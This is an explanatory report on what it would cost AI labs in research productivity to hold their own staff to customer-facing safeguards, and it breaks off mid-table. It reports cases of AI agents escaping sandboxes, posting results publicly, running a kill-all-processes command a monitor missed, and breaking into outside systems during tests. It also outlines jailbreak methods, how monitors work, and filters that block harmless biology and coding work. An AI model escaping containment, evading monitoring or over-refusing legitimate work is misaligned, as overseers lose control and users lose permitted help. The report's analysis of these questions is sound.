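# The productivity cost of applying customer-facing safeguards to an AI lab's own staff

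## Which safeguards do customers meet, and how does staff access differ?

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind place safeguards between their models and paying customers. These include written rules, account checks, training that makes a model refuse some requests, filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and monitoring. The labs' own staff often work without some of them. The productivity cost of a safeguard is the share of its research output that a lab would lose by keeping the safeguard on for staff, given the same people and computing power. No lab has published a measurement of the whole loss, so an estimate has to draw on the labs' disclosures, studies of software teams, and the record of other sciences that put controls on their own researchers.

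### A customer's request

A programmer might give a model the code of a web server, ask it to find security flaws, and then ask for a short program that proves one of the flaws is real. The request could be innocent or not, because people who defend computer systems and people who break into them both often need such help.

The usage policy, the company's written rules on what a model may be used for, applies before the programmer types anything. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, it divides the rules into universal standards, high-risk uses and additional guidelines, and adds a verification programme for "dual-use" security research, which could serve either defence or attack. The policy can't stop misuse by itself, but the company can close accounts that break it, and engineers use it to decide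 what the other safeguards should prevent.

Customers may also face identity checks and account bans. By April 2026 Anthropic was asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, for government identity documents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The revised privacy policy behind these checks does not apply to business customers, as Techzine noted, so a programmer on an employer's plan may never face them. Grounds for a ban include repeated breaches of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026.

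The request then reaches the model, which may refuse it. Developers teach refusals after the main training run by showing the model examples of requests to turn down and rewarding answers that human or AI graders prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says this training changes the model's behavior but not its underlying abilities. Users can sometimes still get an answer by rewording a request or splitting it into steps, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals. Fixing these weaknesses may make the model refuse ordinary medical questions too.

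That weakness is why labs add blocking classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs in real time and stop those they flag as dangerous. Claude Fable 5, for example, which Anthropic released in June 2026, launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting one model's answers to train another). When a classifier fired, the system handed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers so that they caught some harmless requests. The programmer's question about flaws might get through, but the proof program probably would not, because Anthropic built the cybersecurity classifiers to cover exploitation, which is the use of a flaw to break in.

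Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff build a safeguard filter. They write rules on what to allow and what to block, develop training data from the rules, and train a small model on the data. They then deliberately set the boundary so that the filter also blocks a margin of requests that are very likely benign. Anyone who works near that boundary will run into false blocks, where a safeguard stops a legitimate request.

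Customers with a real need can ask for an exemption, so some of them also work with the filters off after being vetted. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and Anthropic offered it first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how, for an earlier generation of models, staff manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy, and how well it protected its own information.

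Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. In offline monitoring, automated systems review these logs and send suspicious cases to human reviewers. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, a lab can use larger and slower classifiers than it could in real time, and it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

### The same request from an employee

If the programmer works for the lab, the usage policy and the account checks matter much less, because the company already knows who its employees are and can discipline them directly. Which model the employee opens matters most.

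Staff may use a model that no customer can get. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release or without one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A more recent example is a system that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, has not gone through the full set of pre-deployment tests, and is not planned for release. Safeguards tend to be added late in a model's development, so an early internal version can lack them simply because nobody has finished building them.

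The employee might instead open a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. This model would write the proof program. Labs keep such versions to measure what a model can do without safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, outsiders tried to trick a guarded model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons, and graders counted the correct details in each answer. The helpful-only model's answers scored higher than those obtained by successful tricks on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic needed this comparison to tell how much its safeguards were degrading an attacker's results.

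"Safeguards off" can also describe a milder case, in which a model runs without the usual classifiers and monitoring but keeps its safety training. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic tests of this kind. Such a model may still refuse. A helpful-only model behind a blocking classifier will try to answer anything, but the classifier may block the answer. A lab's statement that staff have an exemption is therefore unclear unless it specifies which layers are removed. Labs can also remove several layers at once by accident. The Next Web reported that, until April 2026, one internal-use flag at Anthropic turned off both blocking and logging for some contractors' conversations, so conversations with that flag never reached a reviewer.

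A request to a coding agent can involve more than a written answer, because the agent is a model that writes and runs code and uses tools over many steps. Inside a lab, it may work directly on company systems. Stix and colleagues sort the possible permissions into reading the company's code and research, writing changes to that code, and executing programs on the computing clusters. An agent with all three could find a flaw in the company's own server and then try the attack on the live machine. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had to describe most of this as conjecture because no lab had disclosed what access its internal systems had. It is less conjectural now, since by August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production codebases.

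Labs do put controls on these agents. OpenAI, for example, has a model review its internal coding agents' sessions after they end and send suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). But Stix and colleagues expect internal safeguards to gradually become weaker than external ones, for two reasons that seem right. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, which its heaviest users will resent. Labs also invest in safety in large part to protect their reputation with customers, which is less at stake when only staff use the model.

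### Misuse by people and harm by models

Safeguards address two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. Anthropic's weapons safeguards, for instance, are aimed at someone without expert training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) tracked groups already abusing its models and tried to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of their attacks.

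The other danger is that the model itself acts harmfully, with no ill-meaning person involved. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report deals with this case, in which a model misuses powerful access inside an organisation. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic's August report concentrates on intentional harm and leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes, although much of the damage in the incidents of summer 2026 was a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Zvi's broader reading is more useful for deciding what controls a lab should put on its agents, because an experiment deleted by mistake is still lost.

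Usage policies and account checks apply only to people. Trained refusals are also aimed mainly at people, though developers hope the same stage of training will shape what a model does on its own. Sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what an agent can reach, mainly constrain the model, as do permission prompts, which require a person to approve an agent's next action. Logging, offline monitoring and classifiers can guard against either misuse by people or harmful actions by the model, depending on what developers design them to detect.

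A filter against hacking can sometimes stop both a person misusing a model and a model acting harmfully by mistake, because it works the same way in either case. In July 2026, Anthropic described tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations while trying to complete an exercise. Nobody was misusing the models, but Anthropic concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

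### Why customer safeguards can fit staff badly

Outside hacking, customer-facing safeguards fit the risks of internal use much less well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives several examples involving a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got out of its sandbox and posted results to a public code repository, although its instructions were to post them only to the company's Slack. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor. When it tested the monitor on earlier sessions, the actions the monitor missed included a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, though the command timed out. Neither case resembles a question about pathogens or explosives, so a filter against weapons questions would have allowed both. OpenAI's monitor reads the whole course of a session,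 and can pause it and alert the user.

Some customer safeguards would block a lab's core work if applied to its staff. Fable 5 launched with a restriction on requests about frontier AI development. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's examples: pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, and the design of AI chips. These are close to what a lab's technical staff are hired to work on. At first the model gave worse answers to such requests without telling users. After researchers protested, Anthropic switched to a visible handover to the weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's reasons for the restriction, which were that its terms forbid customers to build competing systems and that foreign adversaries should not catch up with the United States. Neither reason applies to Anthropic's employees. Applying this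 filter to them would greatly reduce their productivity and add almost no safety, unless slowing the research were itself the aim.

Biology falls somewhere in between. In August 2026 Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests in areas such as virology and molecular design went to a weaker model. Anthropic also said its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. The filter would probably slow them by less than a factor of ten, since the weaker model would have helped them too, but it would plainly slow them more than it would slow a colleague who tests billing software. The filter guards against people seeking biological weapons, and a staff member could be one of them. It therefore makes sense to estimate lost productivity separately for each safeguard and each kind of work.

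### How a safeguard costs research time

The productivity cost of a safeguard is one minus the ratio of research output with it on to research output with it off. As an invented example, if a researcher sends a model 60 requests in an eight-hour day, a filter wrongly stops one in fifty, and each stop wastes ten minutes, the average loss is 12 minutes, or 2.5% of the day. Output could fall by less than 2.5% if the researcher turns to another task in the meantime, or by more if the blocked request holds up a whole team's experiment.

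This running cost is separate from the one-off cost of building or repairing a safeguard. As an example of a one-off cost, Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it built a classifier for them. The running cost of that classifier is the time people spend on its alerts.

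Running costs arise by six routes:

- When a safeguard stops a legitimate request, the researcher has to reword it, settle for a weaker model's answer or give up.
- Classifiers add delay and use computing power, and both grow with the amount of text they have to check.
- An agent that needs approval sits idle until somebody answers the permission prompt, and that person has to break off other work to do it.
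- Staff who need a restricted model or an exemption wait while someone considers their case.
- Flagged sessions and code changes need people to judge them, and those people could otherwise be doing research.
- Employees who know that others may read their logs can become cautious about odd but useful experiments, or move the work to a tool with fewer controls.

A lab has some choice about which of these burdens it takes on. Offline monitoring doesn't make anyone wait, but it creates cases for people to read and finds damage only after it has happened. A monitor that can pause a session may prevent the damage, but it interrupts work. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

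## What do labs apply to their own staff, and what does the law require?

Researchers at AI labs already work under some of these safeguards, but the companies have published only some of the details. Most of what they have published is about monitoring to catch models that misbehave. They have said much less about whether the filters on customers' requests also apply to staff requests. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require large developers to assess and report certain risks, but they don't require labs to apply customer-facing safeguards to their own employees.

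### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The best comparison between companies comes from a questionnaire used for the *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. Three of the questions concern "broad" internal deployment, meaning that many teams in the company, not just the developers testing a model, can use it for normal work.

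The institute asked whether outside safety testing finished before or after broad internal use began, and how much risk management the company required for such use. It also asked which safeguards the company required, and offered five main options:

- filters against misuse, in areas such as hacking and biology
- time-limited access to helpful-only models, for staff who apply with a legitimate research need
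- logs of all internal use, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity, whether by people or by models
- live monitoring that edits or replaces suspicious outputs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, asked companies the same questions as the July 2025 edition. The table gives the answers on safeguards. Z.ai is a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu.

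| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pointed to its safety framework, which adds safeguards during development for models of "Critical" capability | Same answer | Described its monitor for internal coding agents |
| Anthropic | No answer | An approach that varies with the product, classifier, type of harm and use | Same answer |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | No answer | No answer |
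| Meta | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| xAI | Logs | Misuse filters; time-limited access to helpful-only models | No answer |
| Z.ai | All five | Time-limited access to helpful-only models; logs | Misuse filters; logs; analysis; live monitoring |

Only xAI and Z.ai have ever told the Future of Life Institute that they require misuse filters for broad internal use, and neither has said so consistently. The three leading American labs have not given a clear yes or no. In its form for the institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it has a "nuanced rigorous approach to safeguards". That probably means some staff requests pass through classifiers and others don't, but outsiders can't tell which.

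Two companies' answers also changed over time. Between July and December 2025, xAI dropped logging from its list and added filters, while stating both times that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use. Z.ai first described its requirements for internal use as less strict than those for release, then as the same, then as less strict again. It seems more likely that different employees filled in the form, or read the questions differently, than that the companies changed their controls this often. The institute publishes what companies tell it and doesn't inspect their systems, so a company's report that it uses filters is fairly weak evidence that it does.

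OpenAI said in all three editions that outside safety tests finished after broad internal deployment, which makes its answer about timing firmer. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use begins.

Following that advice would delay staff's access to each new model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If a lab held every model back from its researchers until the customer version was ready, it could lose several weeks of early use per model. Finishing safeguards sooner would not recover all of that time, because labs also use the internal period to test and adjust the model. Zvi, who is otherwise critical of Anthropic's safety arguments, thinks pilot use inside the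 company is a valuable test if the company monitors it properly.

### Anthropic's plans for its own staff

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, lists safety goals with target dates. One heading covers preventing dangerous use of the company's models "within Anthropic itself" as well as through its products, which is an unusually direct acknowledgement that staff could misuse a model. However, the safeguards goal under that heading is a system for investigating attacks by users of Anthropic's products.

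The goal that would affect staff most is what Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", which has a target date of 1 January 2027. The company wants to keep complete, central records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It hopes to catch theft or sabotage of its models, and manipulation of training runs by employees, outside attackers or models.

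As described, this is offline monitoring on a very large scale, so once running it should reduce productivity mainly through the time spent investigating alerts and any caution it causes among researchers. A virologist at the company would still get an answer to a question about viruses, unless some other safeguard blocked it.

The target date is not guaranteed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes roadmap goals as public goals rather than hard commitments. The company has revised several of them this year. It postponed one security goal by more than four months to concentrate on another, and decided not to set a new goal on data retention, though it said work on the subject would continue. It also finished a goal on automated attacks against its own safeguards early. In October, about ten weeks before the target date,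 it still listed "eyes on everything" as unfinished.

In the policy, Anthropic also comes close to saying whether staff should face customer-style rules. It recommends that, once AI automates research or greatly speeds it up, every frontier developer show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to do much more catastrophic harm. It notes that this argument has to account for internal tools that are less restricted than products. It expects developers to need an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop staff, including the chief executive, from getting round it.

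Anthropic does not promise to adopt an internal usage policy itself. It lists one only among its recommendations for the whole industry, not among the steps it plans to take regardless of its competitors. Its own plan for the same stage relies on "eyes on everything", tests of how its models behave, and published risk reports. Anthropic separates the two because, it argues, if one careful company slows down alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is reasonable for measures that take a lot of research time. It is much weaker for a written usage policy, which would take very little, and weaker for controls on a small number of employees with highly privileged access.

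This may matter soon. The policy counts the stage as reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI-driven research had doubled the rate of progress. In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems will fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Zvi reports that the internal-only Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's own test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

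### How Anthropic reviews an internal launch

Anthropic's main review of internal models is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a report covers every publicly deployed model. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic judges that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either through its own harmful behaviour or through automated research. Any model Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

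If a model becomes available to staff between two reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis, counted from when it determines that it has such a model in internal use. The next full report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Under these rules, researchers can start using the model before Anthropic publishes its explanation.

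The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a report is adequate. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model at the automated-research stage and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can ask for an outside review at other times. Zvi writes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and argues that it should for the next one.

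The August report shows the limits of this kind of review. It described the situation up to 15 July, and Zvi thinks a month's delay, once fine, is now rather long. It dealt with harmful behaviour by models, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, but did not include cyberattacks among its core threats. The main analysis would therefore not cover an employee who used Model 2 to break into another company's server, even if the damage were serious.

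None of this slows a researcher's daily requests. The people who test the model and write the report do the work, which is closer to a fixed amount per model than an amount per question. Researchers also can't learn from any of this which filters are on.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has been the most specific about why it restricts internal use. It told the institute that internal deployment becomes a concern once models are very good at hacking, "not because of misuse", but because they might succeed if they tried to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage research. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, therefore requires safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal deployment of any model OpenAI rates "High" for cybersecurity.

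The Future of Life Institute lists the framework's four example measures. A second AI can supervise the agent, people can approve its actions, the model can present its reasoning in a form that people can check, and the company can keep logs that nobody can edit, for later review. Requiring human approval for every action could reduce productivity far more than requiring it only for actions the supervising AI passes on. OpenAI's monitor covers all "standard" internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and alerts the company to actions that may break its security or compliance rules. It could therefore catch some misuse by staff, although OpenAI does not give that as the reason for it.

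Google DeepMind's commitment is conditional. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, covers models that reach a set level of stealth and awareness of their own situation. The company will consider the risk from high-risk internal deployments of those models and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether any internal deployment has triggered extra safeguards, or whether the filters on Google's public models also apply to its researchers.

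Meta promises to assess regularly whether internal use of its frontier models could lead to catastrophe, and to give the relevant authorities a summary where appropriate. It also promises faster updates if relevant capabilities rise at an unprecedented rate. These commitments don't specify any control that a Meta engineer would notice.

The Future of Life Institute found no public plan for monitoring or controlling internal deployment at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that all four declined to fill in the 2026 survey. They may have controls that they don't discuss. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before most of that summer's incidents and the changes that followed, so its account of every company is probably somewhat out of date.

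A published control may not be running. For example, the internal-use flag at Anthropic that The Next Web reported on went uncorrected for almost a year.

The companies' disclosures suggest a starting point for estimating the lost productivity. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already work under a good deal of logging and monitoring, and there will be more if Anthropic meets its January target. Customer-facing safeguards would therefore further reduce their productivity mostly through refusals and blocking classifiers, and much less through added monitoring.

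### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so giving a model to employees is not deployment, and internal use is covered separately.

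Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and precautions when it decides to release a model or use one extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. The developer must send summaries of any assessments of this internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets in writing.

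Under SB 53, a single incident is "catastrophic" only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model helping with mass-casualty weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The company's duties under the law would not cover an employee who misused an unfiltered model to harass a former colleague.

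Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of reportable incident directly concerns internal use. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company can detect this only if it monitors its internal models to some extent, but the law does not specify how closely it must do so.

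New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Maheshwari and colleagues name it alongside California's SB 53 as one of the main legal frameworks bearing on the risks of internal use. The act's final text largely follows SB 53, including on internal use. The main practical difference for a lab is a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

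Neither state requires a lab to train refusals into the models its staff use, run blocking classifiers on staff requests, or hold staff to the customer usage policy. A company could give its researchers a helpful-only model and meet both laws by assessing the risk of doing so and explaining how it manages that risk. These laws slow research only slightly, since a few specialists can write the assessments while everyone else keeps working.

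The state laws could still make staff safeguards binding indirectly. California requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a lab promised in its framework to filter employees' requests and then didn't, it would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The lab could change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons. This gives companies some reason to keep their promises about internal use vague, which may help explain why the public documents reveal so little. California also keeps the summaries of internal-use assessments out of public records, so outsiders can't get the missing details from them.

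### The European Union and its research exemption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, providers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing such a model as well as from selling or using it. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

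A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one accepted way to meet these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it by December 2025, xAI had signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined. Signatories report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

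The Code's examples of safety measures include the kinds of filters and trained refusals that customers encounter. But signatories choose the measures that suit the risks they have found, and the Code doesn't require them to apply those measures to employees. The formal report on a model is due when the company places the model on the EU market, which may never happen if only staff use it.

Whether the Act covers internal work is disputed. The question became urgent after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers responded that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg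 report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The lawyers' argument starts from Article 2, which exempts research, testing or development activity on a model from the Act before the company places the model on the market or puts it into service. Researchers' use of an unreleased model to write code and run experiments seems to qualify. The lawyers can also cite recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the Act. Under that recital, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

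The Commission has good replies. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which would mean little if all development were exempt. Under Recital 97 itself, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The research exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although it isn't clear that this phrase was meant to include a test that reached live systems by accident. A company would also find it hard to call its use of a model "purely internal" when the model writes much of the code in its products.

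The exemption looks weakest for a model that a company sells in Europe and also gives to its staff, because the company has plainly placed that model on the market. It looks strongest for an internal-only model like Anthropic's Model 2. That would be awkward, because internal-only models may be a lab's most capable and have the fewest safeguards.

If the Commission won, a lab would have to assess the risks of internal use in Europe and take suitable precautions, but it would still not have to give employees the customer version. The lab could argue that sandboxes, logs and monitoring were enough. The Commission could reject that argument in a particular case, for instance if it found that staff could easily get help with a biological weapon. The obvious remedy might then be a blocking classifier on biology requests, which would mostly slow down the company's biologists.

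## How often do classifiers and refusals stop legitimate research?

For most of a lab's staff, classifiers and refusals probably don't stop legitimate research often. In a month-long test on real traffic, one set of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of customers' requests. The filters on the strongest 2026 models seem to flag requests more often, and they mainly obstruct people who work on biology and computer security. No lab appears to have published a count of false blocks among its own employees, so all the available figures come from customers.

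### How engineers set the threshold

A blocking classifier scores each request or answer for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Innocent and dangerous requests can get similar scores because they cover the same topics. Anthropic points out, for example, that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Someone planning an attack might ask many of the same questions as those scientists. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more scientists.

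Engineers may decide first how many false blocks they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one that read users' messages and one that read the model's answers. They kept the combination that caught the most attacks without exceeding set limits on false blocks. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-block rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A published rate therefore partly reflects how much inconvenience a company thought its customers would tolerate. A lab could choose a looser threshold for its staff.

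Even a good classifier can block far more innocent requests than malicious ones, because so few requests are malicious. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. It will block about 500 innocent requests, so 84% of its blocks will be mistakes. A lab's employees are presumably even less likely than its customers to be building weapons, so nearly every block they ran into would be a mistake.

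Better classifiers ease this trade-off. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, and those trained on more data, generally caught more attacks at the same false-block rate. But larger classifiers cost more to run, and a company won't always use its strongest one. In May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers it was deploying were smaller than those it had tested in a public challenge. It had also tuned them to make fewer false blocks, and it warned that they might be easier to break as a result.

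### What Anthropic measured in 2025 and early 2026

Sharma and colleagues designed their first prototype to be as hard to break as possible. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours trying, and found no method that reliably got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and few researchers could have worked with a refusal rate that high.

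The team then rewrote the rules to describe harmless subjects in much more detail, reset the thresholds and retrained the classifiers. With rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-block rate fell to about 1.74%. With rules covering only chemical weapons, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. How often a filter blocks harmless requests seems to depend largely on how many subjects it covers.

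The 0.38-point figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which the team drew at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. Because that count is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. With the same classifiers, the system blocked 95% of simulated attacks, up from 14%.

The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A lab with a fixed number of chips could therefore handle about 19% fewer model requests. In 2025 this could easily have slowed research more than the false blocks did, at least for teams that run models at large scale.

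Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed most of the computing overhead in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their final system screens every conversation with a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activity the model already produces. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together, and the system blocks an answer only if the combined score is high enough. The probe averages its scores over a run of words, so one alarming word is less likely to stop a harmless answer.

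The team tested this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real requests without acting on them. The table compares the final system with three earlier ones. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack requests | Share of customer requests refused |
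|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%. That exaggerates the improvement for users, since the older system in their comparison refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than two of the intermediate ones. The big reduction was in compute. If the older system used about as much compute as the one Sharma and colleagues measured, the final version adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

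The 0.05% includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so the false-block rate on this traffic must be somewhat lower. But the figure was measured for classifiers that block weapons questions, on the ordinary mix of customer requests, so it is weak evidence about classifiers that also cover hacking, or about customers who work with pathogens every day.

### The filters on 2026 models

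Anthropic does not appear to have published a rate per request for Fable 5. Its launch figure, under 5% of sessions, is not directly comparable to 0.05% of requests because a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session with 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one block. Most chats are much shorter, though, so the rate per request has probably risen.

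Anthropic also said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made its cybersecurity classifiers more cautious, so that they block a much larger margin of probably innocent requests than in any earlier launch. The classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as requests to find security vulnerabilities.

Soon after launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and every weaker model it tested could write the same demonstration. The new classifier therefore seems to have added little direct protection. It could greatly reduce productivity inside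 a lab, because so many of the staff write and debug code. Anthropic didn't say how much more often the new classifier fired.

The company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. An August update cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, but it helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework much more than it helped professional biologists.

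*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes bug reports about blocked harmless messages and a refusal to help edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect". Another user asked for access to work on laboratory management systems that involved no research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. These complaints show what kinds of mistakes the filters made, but not how often they made them, because people rarely file a report when a request goes through. The complaints date from June, before the August update.

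False positives remain a problem. Anthropic told Fortune in June that users might see more of them as it adjusted the classifiers to new threats, and on the help page for the current version, Fable 5.2, it still promises fewer in future. Anthropic says a weaker model may still answer most blocked requests, but some get no answer, including attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. A lab's safety researchers study that reasoning as part of their normal work.

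Refusals by the model seem to be a smaller problem than classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rarely refused harmless prompts about topics in the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing or political bias. Those tests are weaker evidence of how they respond to a virologist or a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses).

### Why the average is misleading

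A filter's overall false-block rate is an average across all its users, weighted by how many requests each sends, so a small team can lose much of its access while the average hardly changes. The published studies contain signs of this. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false blocks was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. Fable 5's launch filters stopped almost every biology question but fired in only a small share of sessions.

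As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lab has 1,000 staff who each send a model 60 requests in an eight-hour day. Ten of them work on biosecurity. The filter wrongly blocks 30% of that team's requests and 0.05% of everyone else's, and each false block wastes ten minutes.

| Illustrative figures | Biosecurity team | Everyone else | Whole lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
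| Requests per day | 600 | 59,400 | 60,000 |
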